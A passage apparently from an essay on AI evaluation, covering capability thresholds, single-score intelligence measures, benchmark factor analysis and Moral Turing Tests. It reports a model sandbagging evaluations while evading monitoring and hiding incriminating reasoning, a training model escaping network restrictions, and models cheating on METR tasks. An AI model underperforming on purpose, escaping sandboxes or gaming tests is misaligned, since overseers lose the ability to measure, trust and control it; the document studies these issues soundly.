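Thresholds also create a reason to do badly on a test, since a low score brings fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers instructed it to evade monitoring, though it respected safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A low score from a model that can do this is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. When OpenAI can't prevent deliberate underperformance, its framework uses a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

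### Later changes

OpenAI has since rated another model as Critical. The model, GPT-6 Cyber, is built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber only as High. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. In practice, a Critical rating has led to stronger safeguards and narrower access but hasn't prevented release.

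OpenAI has also added checks during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, practical use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. This resembles a stop-at-first-failure rule, except that the developer can improve the model or its safeguards and try again. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

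Even the first stage carries some danger. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Google DeepMind (2025) also uses thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas in April 2026. It applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which gives some protection if a test underestimates the model's capabilities.

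At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. It described perplexity as the closest approximation to a model's IQ.

To go beyond the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Better text prediction couldn't make up for failing this condition, which may be hard to meet. OpenAI found Astra less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

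## What single-score tests show and hide

OpenAI would base its proposed thresholds on perplexity, which describes a model with one number. Legg and Hutter's survey describes an older proposal, by a researcher named Mahoney, to replace the Turing test with a text compression test, since a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. In 2007, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about one. One objection was that a good compressor might not make a generally useful AI. Language models have weakened this objection, because they learn mainly by predicting text and can do many other things.

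Most single scores combine results from many tasks, so a single-score test is often a battery whose designer reports only the combined score. Hernández-Orallo lists three common ways to combine the results: taking the worst, the best or a weighted average. Taking the worst amounts to a conjunctive rule, because every result has to reach the pass mark. An average is compensatory, meaning that a high result on one task can make up for a low result on another, and it makes sense only if the results are on comparable scales. If one task has a maximum of 1 and another a maximum of 10,000, the second task almost entirely determines the average.

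### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious average of this kind is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after everything that has happened so far.
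- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
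- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

In one simple environment, the agent chooses "up" or "down" on each turn and earns a reward only if it chose the other option on the turn before. The available reward halves every turn, which keeps the total reward within the limit. An agent does well if it notices that alternating earns rewards.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the first four numbers but continues with 58, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

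To see the effect of the weights, suppose three environments have descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that earns 0.9 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores 0.9/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.14. A specialist that earns the full reward in the third environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. For this reason, Deep Blue would have a very low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards in which situations.

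Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding K requires checking whether any shorter program also describes the environment. Some of these programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that successive approximations approach the true value but never determine it exactly. A practical test would run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replace K with something computable. Legg and Hutter suggest a measure by Leonid Levin that also accounts for how long a program runs.

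Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, tried prototypes of a test of this kind. He gave the same tests to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns which action brings the most reward in each situation, and checked whether the scores reflected the expected difference in intelligence. This is a sensible first check, but it relies on a prior judgement of who is more intelligent, which a universal measure is supposed to replace. It would be little help in comparing two unfamiliar machines, because nobody would know what scores to expect.

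The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But ten extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024, so two evaluators using different languages might rank the same agents differently.

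V is a problem for a moral test because it measures how much reward an agent collects but not how the agent collects it. If an environment rewards overcharging customers, an agent that overcharges them gets a higher score.

### The Survival Game

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on natural selection, in which a species has to find a solution before it runs out of attempts. In the paper's Survival Game, an agent keeps trying until it succeeds, and the evaluator counts the failures, where fewer failures count as more intelligence at that task.

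The number of failures varies from one question to the next, so the test uses its whole distribution, especially how quickly large numbers of failures become rare. That speed determines which of three levels the agent is on. In the table, *x* is the number of failures.

| Level | Average number of failures | Variance | Probability of *x* failures falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Infinite | Infinite | More slowly than 1/*x*² |
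| Capable | Finite | Infinite | Faster than 1/*x*² but more slowly than 1/*x*³ |
| Autonomous | Finite | Finite | Faster than 1/*x*³ |

The thresholds come from the definition of an average, which is the sum of each number of failures, *x*, multiplied by its probability. If the probability falls as 1/*x*², the terms fall only as 1/*x*, and the sum grows without limit. The variance uses the square of *x*, so it is finite only if the probability falls faster still.

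One measure therefore yields stages, and they form a true sequence because a count with a finite variance must also have a finite average. But the stages measure only reliability at a single task. Zhan and colleagues think that an artificial general intelligence should reach the Autonomous Level in at least every basic human task, which again requires a battery of tests that the agent must pass in full.

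Most AI systems give every possible answer a score, so instead of making the agent try repeatedly, the researchers rank the answers by score and count those above the right one as failures. They first did this with three programs that recognise handwritten digits. The simplest was at the Limited Level, a somewhat better one was at the Capable Level, and one designed for images came close to the Autonomous Level. On harder tasks, such as finding the photograph that matches a description, even the best vision models they tested were at the Limited Level. For these models, the probability of *x* failures fell roughly as 1/*x*^1.7 or more slowly. With an exponent of 1.7, 1,000 failures are only about 2,500 times rarer than ten.

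One of Zhan and colleagues' tests has 1,000 categories of image, so a model can fail at most 999 times and its average number of failures must be finite. They therefore treat a number of failures close to trying every possibility as if it were infinite. For writing and mathematics, they count the failures before the model produces one particular human answer, so other good answers count as failures. They assume that this doesn't affect the level, but they hadn't yet verified part of that assumption.

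"Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error" is best known for projecting that a model would need 10²⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach the Autonomous Level in general language tasks. The chips to hold it would cost 40 million times the market value of Apple. The projection assumes that models improve only by getting bigger, and at the same rate as before. It is a poor forecast because training models to reason step by step has also improved them.

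The Survival Game is most useful when failed attempts do little harm, as in a search for a mathematical proof. It treats all failures alike, so it is less useful when a single failure does harm. A travel-booking agent that always finds the right flight within three attempts would be at the Autonomous Level, even if it bought a ticket on every attempt.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI fits one score to many benchmarks. Its method assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the model's expected result is

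1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 120, and 12% on one with a difficulty of 160. A computer finds the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the published results.

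A single scale can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests. An old model may have results only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but models released in between have results on both, which makes the comparison possible. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), Ho and colleagues (2025) used 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale in this way. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in 2025. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 167 in September 2026. The units are arbitrary, so Astra's 11% higher score doesn't mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

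The formula makes the strong assumption that each model has one capability, so it predicts that all benchmarks will rank the models in the same order. If one model is better at mathematics and another at remembering conversations, the index treats the difference as noise.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, scores models in hours. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model may be much faster.

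Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon, and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. It would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Someone who needed it to succeed 99% of the time could trust it only with tasks of up to just over a minute. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can replace a person for two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A length of time is easier to understand than points on an index, and it has no maximum of 100%. But METR can still run out of long tasks, and it warned in May 2026 that its current set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

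### Do models have a general factor?

How well one score can describe a model depends on how strongly its abilities correlate. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extremes: either every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, or all of them measure one general ability plus noise. Factor analysis can show which is closer to the truth.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 language models, and four papers from 2026 studied newer ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu both used results from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Zhu's results are from July 2026 and include four tests of paid professional work or using software tools. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed the pattern over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133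 benchmarks, but more than three-quarters of the possible scores were missing. The figures below come from models with complete results.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 | 78% |
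| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

(Zhu counts the same model at different reasoning settings separately. The 66% for Ilić and Gignac is the figure that Krakauer gives, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis by Ryan Kearns, agrees. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85%.)

Krakauer notes that the first factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. So language models seem to have a stronger general factor than humans do, which is surprising given how uneven the models' abilities looked in *A Definition of AGI*. Part of the explanation is that the studies that found this factor relied mostly on academic questions and programming, whereas *A Definition of AGI* also tested hearing, vision and long-term memory.

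Test scores also rise together partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Across schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age, and release dates can have the same effect on benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu did the same, the first factor's share of the variance the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor remains after all these adjustments, but it is weaker than the raw figures suggest.

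Researchers disagree about what test scores reflect besides the general factor. After Krakauer removed that factor from his data, models that did unusually well in competition mathematics also tended to do well in graduate-level science, while models that did unusually well in school arithmetic tended to do well in programming and badly in science. He takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. The average remaining correlation of −0.24 is not evidence of trade-offs between abilities, because removing a factor to which five tests contribute almost equally forces the average to be about −0.25, whatever the models are like. Only the differences in correlation between pairs of tests are informative, and they come from 19 models.

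Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors predicted missing scores better than any other number. The first is general capability. The second separates programming and handling long texts from competition mathematics and searching the web. The second factor doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at one end and the much stronger GPT-5.4 is near the other.

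*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzed 5,055 models' answers to 858 individual questions instead of their total scores. It describes three factors, which are quantitative reasoning, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. The last is relevant to a moral test because it is somewhat related to truthfulness, although a model can avoid misconceptions and still lie. However, the researchers chose the number of factors and used a method that keeps them uncorrelated, so the result can't show that models have three independent abilities. Other studies have found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. Zhu points out that the number depends on the rule for when to stop adding factors as well as on the data.

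### What a single score does better

A single score lets evaluators follow progress over several years. A benchmark stops being useful for this once every new model gets close to full marks, and a battery loses a sub-test each time this happens. The Epoch index can replace an old benchmark with a harder one and keep the same scale. An evaluator with a profile of ten abilities would have to explain what happened to each ability.

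A single-score test is also cheap. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that developers now publish results on 40 or more benchmarks for a new model, and that running them can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Their method used a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a typical error of 3.93 points out of 100. A cheaper set had a typical error of 4.55 points. For 27 models released after the data the method had learned from, the typical error was 4.83 points.

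An error of four points is acceptable when deciding whether a model deserves a closer look, but not when choosing between two models that are two points apart. The method also predicts the scores that developers and others would publish, including any exaggeration. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't conclude that the other benchmarks are unnecessary, since running one can show where a model fails.

When abilities rise together, even a plain average of test scores predicts results well. For each of the four tests of professional work and tool use, Zhu predicted models' results from their average score on the other tests, and this accounted for 77% of the differences between models.

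### What a single score hides

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

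Both scores came from the same model running in different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that doesn't favour any developer. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. Changing the harness can shift a benchmark score by more than five points, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, but here the gap was 37 points.

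Both scores are useful. The Foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison between models, while the higher one is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. Quoting either score without naming the harness would be a mistake. A battery of tests could also help explain the gap. If Astra did well on separate tests of reasoning and badly on tests of memory, the special harness was probably making up for its weak memory.

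METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is even harder to interpret. The horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. When a model cheats, an evaluator can count the run as a failure because the model didn't do the task, count it as a success because the model met the formal requirements, or leave it out. The lowest figure presumably comes from counting cheating as failure. The two higher figures are also far beyond the 16 hours that METR considers measurable.

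A buyer would probably care more about the cheating than about the time horizon. Suppose METR counts cheating as failure, and two models both have a time horizon of 11 hours. On longer tasks, one tries honestly and fails, while the other cheats. Only the first is fit to work without supervision. A test battery that reported ability and honesty separately would show the difference.

A single score can also suggest a general ability that isn't there. Legg and Hutter point out that a human IQ test assumes the person isn't just a collection of programs, each written for one type of IQ question. That is safe to assume of people, but a machine could be built that way, and it might get a respectable IQ while being "next to useless" at anything else. Adding sub-tests makes such a machine harder to build, though a developer who knows them all in advance can prepare it for each one.

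### When a battery adds information

Tests in a battery can have different names and still measure mostly the same thing. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, all ten benchmarks depended strongly on the same factor, although many people treat them as measures of different things. Publishing ten such scores side by side tells readers little more than publishing their average would.

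Zhu proposes two checks for a new benchmark.

1. **Structure.** Remove the effect of release dates from all the scores, and see whether the new benchmark stands apart from the general factor.
2. **Prediction.** Predict the new benchmark from the others, first with their plain average and then with several factors, and see whether the second prediction is better.

The four tests of professional work failed the first check and passed the second. With several factors, the share of differences Zhu could predict rose from 77% to 81%. This gain was small, disappeared with some other statistical methods, and was as large for most of the other eight benchmarks. The gain suggests that the battery as a whole measures more than one ability, but not that the tests of professional work measure something special.

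The second check is also weaker than it looks. If the other benchmarks can predict scores on a new one almost perfectly, there is little reason to run it, even if the best prediction uses several factors. Zhu acknowledges that showing what a benchmark adds requires a different comparison, such as one with results outside the battery. A designer would therefore do better to ask whether the new score improves predictions of something that matters in use, such as how many of an agent's bookings customers have to correct.

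Separate scores can be worth having even when they are closely correlated. The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. If two tests correlate that strongly and their scores follow a bell curve, about one in five agents in the top half on one test will be in the bottom half on the other. This hardly matters for a chart of progress over several years, but it matters a great deal for a certificate, because someone will rely on the particular agent that has it. It also matters a great deal when choosing between models released in the same month, because they differ less in general capability and the release date no longer helps to tell them apart.

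These studies can't show whether moral competence follows the general factor, because nearly all their tests measure skill and knowledge. The data of Zeng and Papailiopoulos give one small hint that it may not, since a benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five out of 133 that depended least on general capability. A very hard mathematics competition was also among the five, so a weak link to general capability doesn't always mean that a test measures something outside ordinary ability. Zhu argues that a benchmark for something the battery doesn't yet cover needs a standard of comparison outside the battery.

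## What a moral sub-test measures

Unlike an arithmetic test, a moral test has no agreed answer key, because people often disagree about what is right and may have good reasons on both sides. Its designer has to choose a standard, and the choice affects what a pass means. Designers have tried ordinary people's behaviour, a theory of how children develop and rules taken from stories.

### The Moral Turing Test

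Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test in 2000 to get around the disagreement over whose ethics are correct. In the simplest version, an interrogator questions a person and a machine as in an ordinary Turing test, but only about morality. The machine counts as a moral agent if interrogators can't identify it more often than chance. An interrogator who thinks lying is always wrong and one who approves of kind lies can both take part, because each only has to identify the machine.

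This version favours machines that talk well. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) quote another version from the same proposal, based on behaviour. The interrogator reads paired descriptions of real actions by a person and a machine, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if interrogators pick it out more often than chance.

Allen, Varner and Zinser also noted that a machine might stand out by behaving better than people. If people who find a wallet sometimes keep the cash, and the machine always returns it, an interrogator could identify the machine by its honesty, and it would fail the test. They therefore suggested a comparative version of the test.

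| Version | What the interrogator compares | The machine passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Answers to questions about morality | Interrogators can't pick it out above chance |
| Action | Descriptions of real actions | Interrogators can't pick it out above chance |
| Comparative | How moral each of the two is | Interrogators don't rate it as less moral than the person |

The comparative version loses the original's main advantage, because an interrogator who has to say which of two actions is less moral must rely on some view of morality. Two panels with different values could therefore reach different verdicts on the same machine. The comparative version can also hide a serious fault. If a machine does better than the person in nine pairs out of ten but empties a customer's bank account in the tenth, a simple tally still favours the machine, because a compensatory rule like this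 lets good results offset bad ones.

Allen and colleagues also mention that matching humans might be too low a standard. A hospital wouldn't want a robot that stole painkillers as often as its staff do. But a higher standard is difficult to define for a machine with many purposes. A good chess computer wins games, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision. It is less clear whether a good household robot should hurry to help a stranger when this delays its work for its owner, or whether the owner should be able to decide that.

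### One machine, two verdicts

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) report what they believe was the first systematic trial of the original and comparative versions of the moral Turing test. They used short written answers instead of conversation. Of ten scenarios, five described somebody breaking a moral rule, such as a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five described somebody breaking only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Students in an introductory philosophy course and GPT-4 each explained in a few sentences why the act was or wasn't wrong.

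The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage in some ways. The researchers picked the best human answers from a pool of 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempt each time. They also corrected grammar on both sides, cut phrases such as "in my opinion", and told GPT-4 to stay within 600 characters because its answers had been much longer than the students'.

The judges were American adults. Of the 299 who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention and comprehension checks. They first compared the answers in each pair without knowing that a machine had written some of them. The comparison covered ten qualities, such as which answer they agreed with more and which writer was more virtuous, and they could state no preference. When asked afterwards who had written the answers, only seven judges guessed that some came from a machine.

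The table shows GPT-4's average lead over the students, which is the number of pairs out of ten in which a judge preferred GPT-4 minus the number in which the judge preferred the student. For example, the lead is 2 if a judge preferred GPT-4 in five pairs, the student in three, and neither in two.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 2.96 |
| Rationality | 2.40 |
| Agreement with the answer | 2.10 |
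| Trustworthiness | 1.54 |
| Virtue | 1.17 |
| Fairness | 1.12 |
| Being a better person | 1.08 |
| Compassion | 0.10 (no significant difference) |

GPT-4 passed the comparative version by a modest margin, and its lead was much larger for intelligence than for virtue. The ten ratings also tended to correlate, so judges may have formed a general impression of each writer and applied it to most of the questions. In that case, a well-organised paragraph would make its writer seem fairer and more trustworthy as well as cleverer, and the moral ratings would partly measure prose quality.

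Aharoni and colleagues next told the judges that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. They chose correctly about 71% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 58% for a scenario about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. So GPT-4 failed the original version of the test with the same answers that had passed the comparative version.

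The researchers suggest that judges may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers were better, a problem that Allen, Varner and Zinser predicted. Judges may also have relied on length and word choice. GPT-4's answers were a quarter longer than the students' on average, and when the researchers asked the judges how the answers differed, 70% selected word choice and 70% selected length. Because the experiment didn't match the answers for length, it can't show whether judges recognised better reasoning or just a machine's style. Length may also have raised the quality ratings, if judges took longer answers to be more thoughtful.

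Neither result shows much about moral judgement in hard cases. Almost everybody agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so in that scenario the judges were comparing explanations of an obvious verdict. They also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which an interrogator would normally use to find out whether somebody understands a reason or is only repeating it.

Newer models may not fail the guessing task as GPT-4 did. Aharoni and colleagues did not tell GPT-4 to pass for a person, so it wrote in its ordinary style. Persona instructions made a great difference to GPT-4.5's results in Jones and Bergen's games, and a newer model with similar instructions might well pass both versions of the moral test. It would have to write more like a student, however, which would make its answers worse by the judges' own ratings.

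The judges were not very willing to consider asking an AI for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet they had preferred GPT-4's answers when they didn't know the source. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may accept harmful guidance uncritically because it sounds good. A machine that does well in the comparative version can make moral claims sound right, including when its advice is bad.

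### Ten-year-olds as the standard

*Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* would pass a healthcare robot if it reacted much as ten-year-old children do. Its marking scheme comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people's reasons for calling something right or wrong develop through six stages, grouped into three levels. The paper turns each level into one stage for a robot.

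| Level | Kohlberg's stages | The robot's stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obedience and punishment; self-interest | Carrying out orders |
| 2 | Social conformity; law and order | Responding to prizes and punishments |
| 3 | Social contract; universal ethics | Following social norms |

The paper's stages don't match Kohlberg's levels well. Kohlberg put punishment and reward in his lowest level, while the paper puts them in its middle stage. A robot might also reach the paper's top stage by conforming to social norms, which would put a person only in Kohlberg's middle level. The paper's reason for the change is that prizes mean nothing to a robot, so the paper focuses on the people who give them. A robot in the middle stage treats their praise and blame as a moral evaluation of its actions.

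The test uses a story about a robot called Aimer that lives with a boy called Minho. Minho has tooth decay and asks for candy, and Aimer brings it, which illustrates the stage of carrying out orders. Minho presses a "like" button, but his mother, father and grandmother press "dislike". In the paper, each parent's opinion counts twice as much as Minho's, so even without the grandmother the total is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. When Minho asks again the next day, Aimer refuses. Minho then tells Aimer to fetch candy secretly from Mina's home next door. Aimer also refuses this, because stealing is wrong, and so reaches the stage of social norms.

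Children say what they would do in Aimer's place. Those who would refuse then choose between two reasons. For the second day, one reason is that Minho's parents asked Aimer not to bring candy, which counts as carrying out orders. The other is that his family don't want him to eat it, which counts as the middle stage. These are hard to tell apart, because his family is mostly his parents. The most obvious moral reason, that sugar is bad for a boy with tooth decay, isn't an option.

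The online survey included 422 pupils from three primary schools in Seoul, 210 in grade four and 212 in grade six. The paper reports average scores from 0 to 4 for each kind of reason, apparently for reasons to bring the candy and reasons to refuse.

| Kind of reason | Grade 4, bring | Grade 4, refuse | Grade 6, bring | Grade 6, refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 2.05 | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.56 |
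| Prizes and punishments | 2.04 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.40 |
| Social norms | 2.00 | 2.96 | 1.68 | 2.69 |

The paper concludes that ten-year-olds are between the first and second stages. It bases this on the scores for the reasons for bringing the candy, which fall slightly from orders to norms among the younger pupils and rise among the older ones. But the younger pupils' three averages differ by only 0.05, while the standard deviation of their individual scores was about 1.7, so the order could easily be due to chance. The pattern is much clearer in the scores for refusing, where both grades put social norms well ahead of the other reasons. If anything, that places the ten-year-olds in the top stage.

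Scoring reasons on both sides is still a good idea. Someone who values a rule only when it supports what they already want isn't reasoning from the rule. The younger pupils scored norms almost a point higher as a reason to refuse than as a reason to bring the candy. They may have been inconsistent in this way, or the norms on one side may have been less relevant. A better test would use the same norm on both sides.

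No machine took part. A machine could score well by recognising which of the listed reasons sounds most principled. But a robot with the judgement of a wise adult wouldn't react like a ten-year-old, so it would fail on a strict reading of the pass rule. The same problem led Allen, Varner and Zinser to the comparative version. The paper claims only that a robot that passes has an "as if" morality, distinct from the autonomous morality of humans.

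### Objections to imitation

A more basic objection is that imitation is the wrong foundation for a moral test. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz made this argument in 2016, pointing out that a machine can pass by deceiving the interrogator. It can also pass with inadequate reasoning, since people often reason badly too. A machine that could behave better than people has no need to, because matching them is enough to pass. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) builds on this argument.

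The worry about deception applies most clearly to the conversation version, where the machine has to pass for a person. GPT-4 did not try to do this in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. But a machine can also deceive in the comparative version, by telling the judges what they like to hear.

Arnold and Scheutz want verification instead. Designers would build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and use to reliably predict what the system will do. An inspector of a travel-booking agent could find the part that ranks the flights and check that the owner's commission doesn't affect the ranking. This check would be better evidence than a hundred good answers to questions about honesty.

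Verification is much harder with a large language model, because nobody has written its rules down. Its written reasoning is not a sure substitute for those rules, since the case of Astra suggests that a model may leave incriminating information out of it. Evaluators still have to rely heavily on behaviour, even though Arnold and Scheutz are right about its weaknesses as evidence.

Stahl (2004), in *The Problem of Autonomous Moral Agents*, expected computers to fail the Moral Turing Test because they don't understand what they process, but he granted them some apparent advantages. A utilitarian, who wants to produce the greatest total benefit, has to add up gains and losses, which computers do quickly. A Kantian has to check whether everybody could act on the same rule without contradiction, which is partly a matter of logic, and a computer has no friends to favour.

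But a moral agent also has to recognize what matters in a situation. Stahl distinguishes data from information, which he defines as data with meaning. A crown, for example, is useful as a crown only to people who know what it means. In his view, computers don't understand such meanings, so they would misjudge situations in ways that reveal that they are computers.

GPT-4's success with the judges counts against this prediction, at least for short answers to simple cases. Stahl could reply that longer conversations would expose the lack of understanding. He could also hold that GPT-4 understood none of its answers, even though they were rated higher than the students' answers. But then passing the comparative version would be no evidence of understanding.

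Thomas and Hussain's own complaint is that talking about morality isn't acting morally. Someone can correctly say that it is good to help people in need and never help anyone. Thomas and Hussain make the same complaint about the action version, since the interrogator only reads descriptions of actions.

The complaint is convincing against the conversation version and against the survey in Seoul, which also asks what a respondent would do. It is less convincing against the action version, which describes things the machine really did. Courts also judge people by accounts of what they did. A more serious problem is that the descriptions have to leave out whether an act was a sacrifice. Giving away $100 may be a real sacrifice for a person and none for a program, but a description that mentioned this difference would identify the machine.

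### Whether a pass is enough

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends the test as a good test of sufficiency, meaning that a machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails may act morally too. This answers some of the objections, including that an unusually honest machine might fail and that GPT-4's style gave it away.

The objection about deception remains, because it concerns machines that pass. Anyone who claims that passing is sufficient has to hold either that no machine could deceive its way through a well-run test, or that behaviour good enough to convince a careful interrogator is moral whatever produces it. People also have little except behaviour by which to judge each other, but they can usually observe it for years, including when the person being judged thinks nobody is watching. A short test gives far less evidence, especially if the machine can tell it is being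 tested.

Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn in the same journal, and Bohn answered with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). In *The Moral Turing Test within the Frame*, Antipov (2025) takes a position between theirs. He considers the test useful for showing that a system is ethically safe, but doesn't treat a pass as proof of morality. The difficulties he lists include imitation, the machine's lack of understanding and the risk of programming errors.

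How much evidence is enough also depends on what the machine will be allowed to do after it passes. A museum might reasonably let a machine that passed the conversation version talk to visitors about ethics. A bank would need to know much more before letting the same machine move its customers' money, because a wrong verdict would do far more harm.

### A rule from a fairy tale

Hromada's later work instead aims to give a machine moral rules that it can apply to new cases. In what he calls moral induction, the agent would infer these rules from stories. The rules are templates, or patterns with gaps for the people and things in a particular situation.

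One of his examples is set in a kindergarten, where an agent has to decide which of two children, one of them poor, should get a toy. The agent applies a rule drawn from a fairy tale, that giving to a poor person is a good deed. Giving the toy to the poor child scores 4 and giving it to the other child scores 1, so the agent chooses the poor child.

Because the rule is written down, a reader can check it, and it contains a mistake. It uses a single variable for both the poor person and the gift. A variable normally stands for the same thing throughout a rule, so, read literally, the rule concerns somebody who gives away a poor person. The toy isn't a poor person, so a program that followed the rule exactly wouldn't apply it to the kindergarten. This is presumably a slip, and a second variable would correct it. But an interrogator who only saw the toy go to the poor child would have had no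 reason to suspect the mistake. This is a small example of why Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification.

The example doesn't show that a machine can learn morals from stories, because Hromada made the templates by hand and had already decided which features of the tale were morally important. An agent that learned for itself would have to make that decision, and it might infer other patterns from fairy tales, such as that stepmothers are wicked or that generosity makes people rich.

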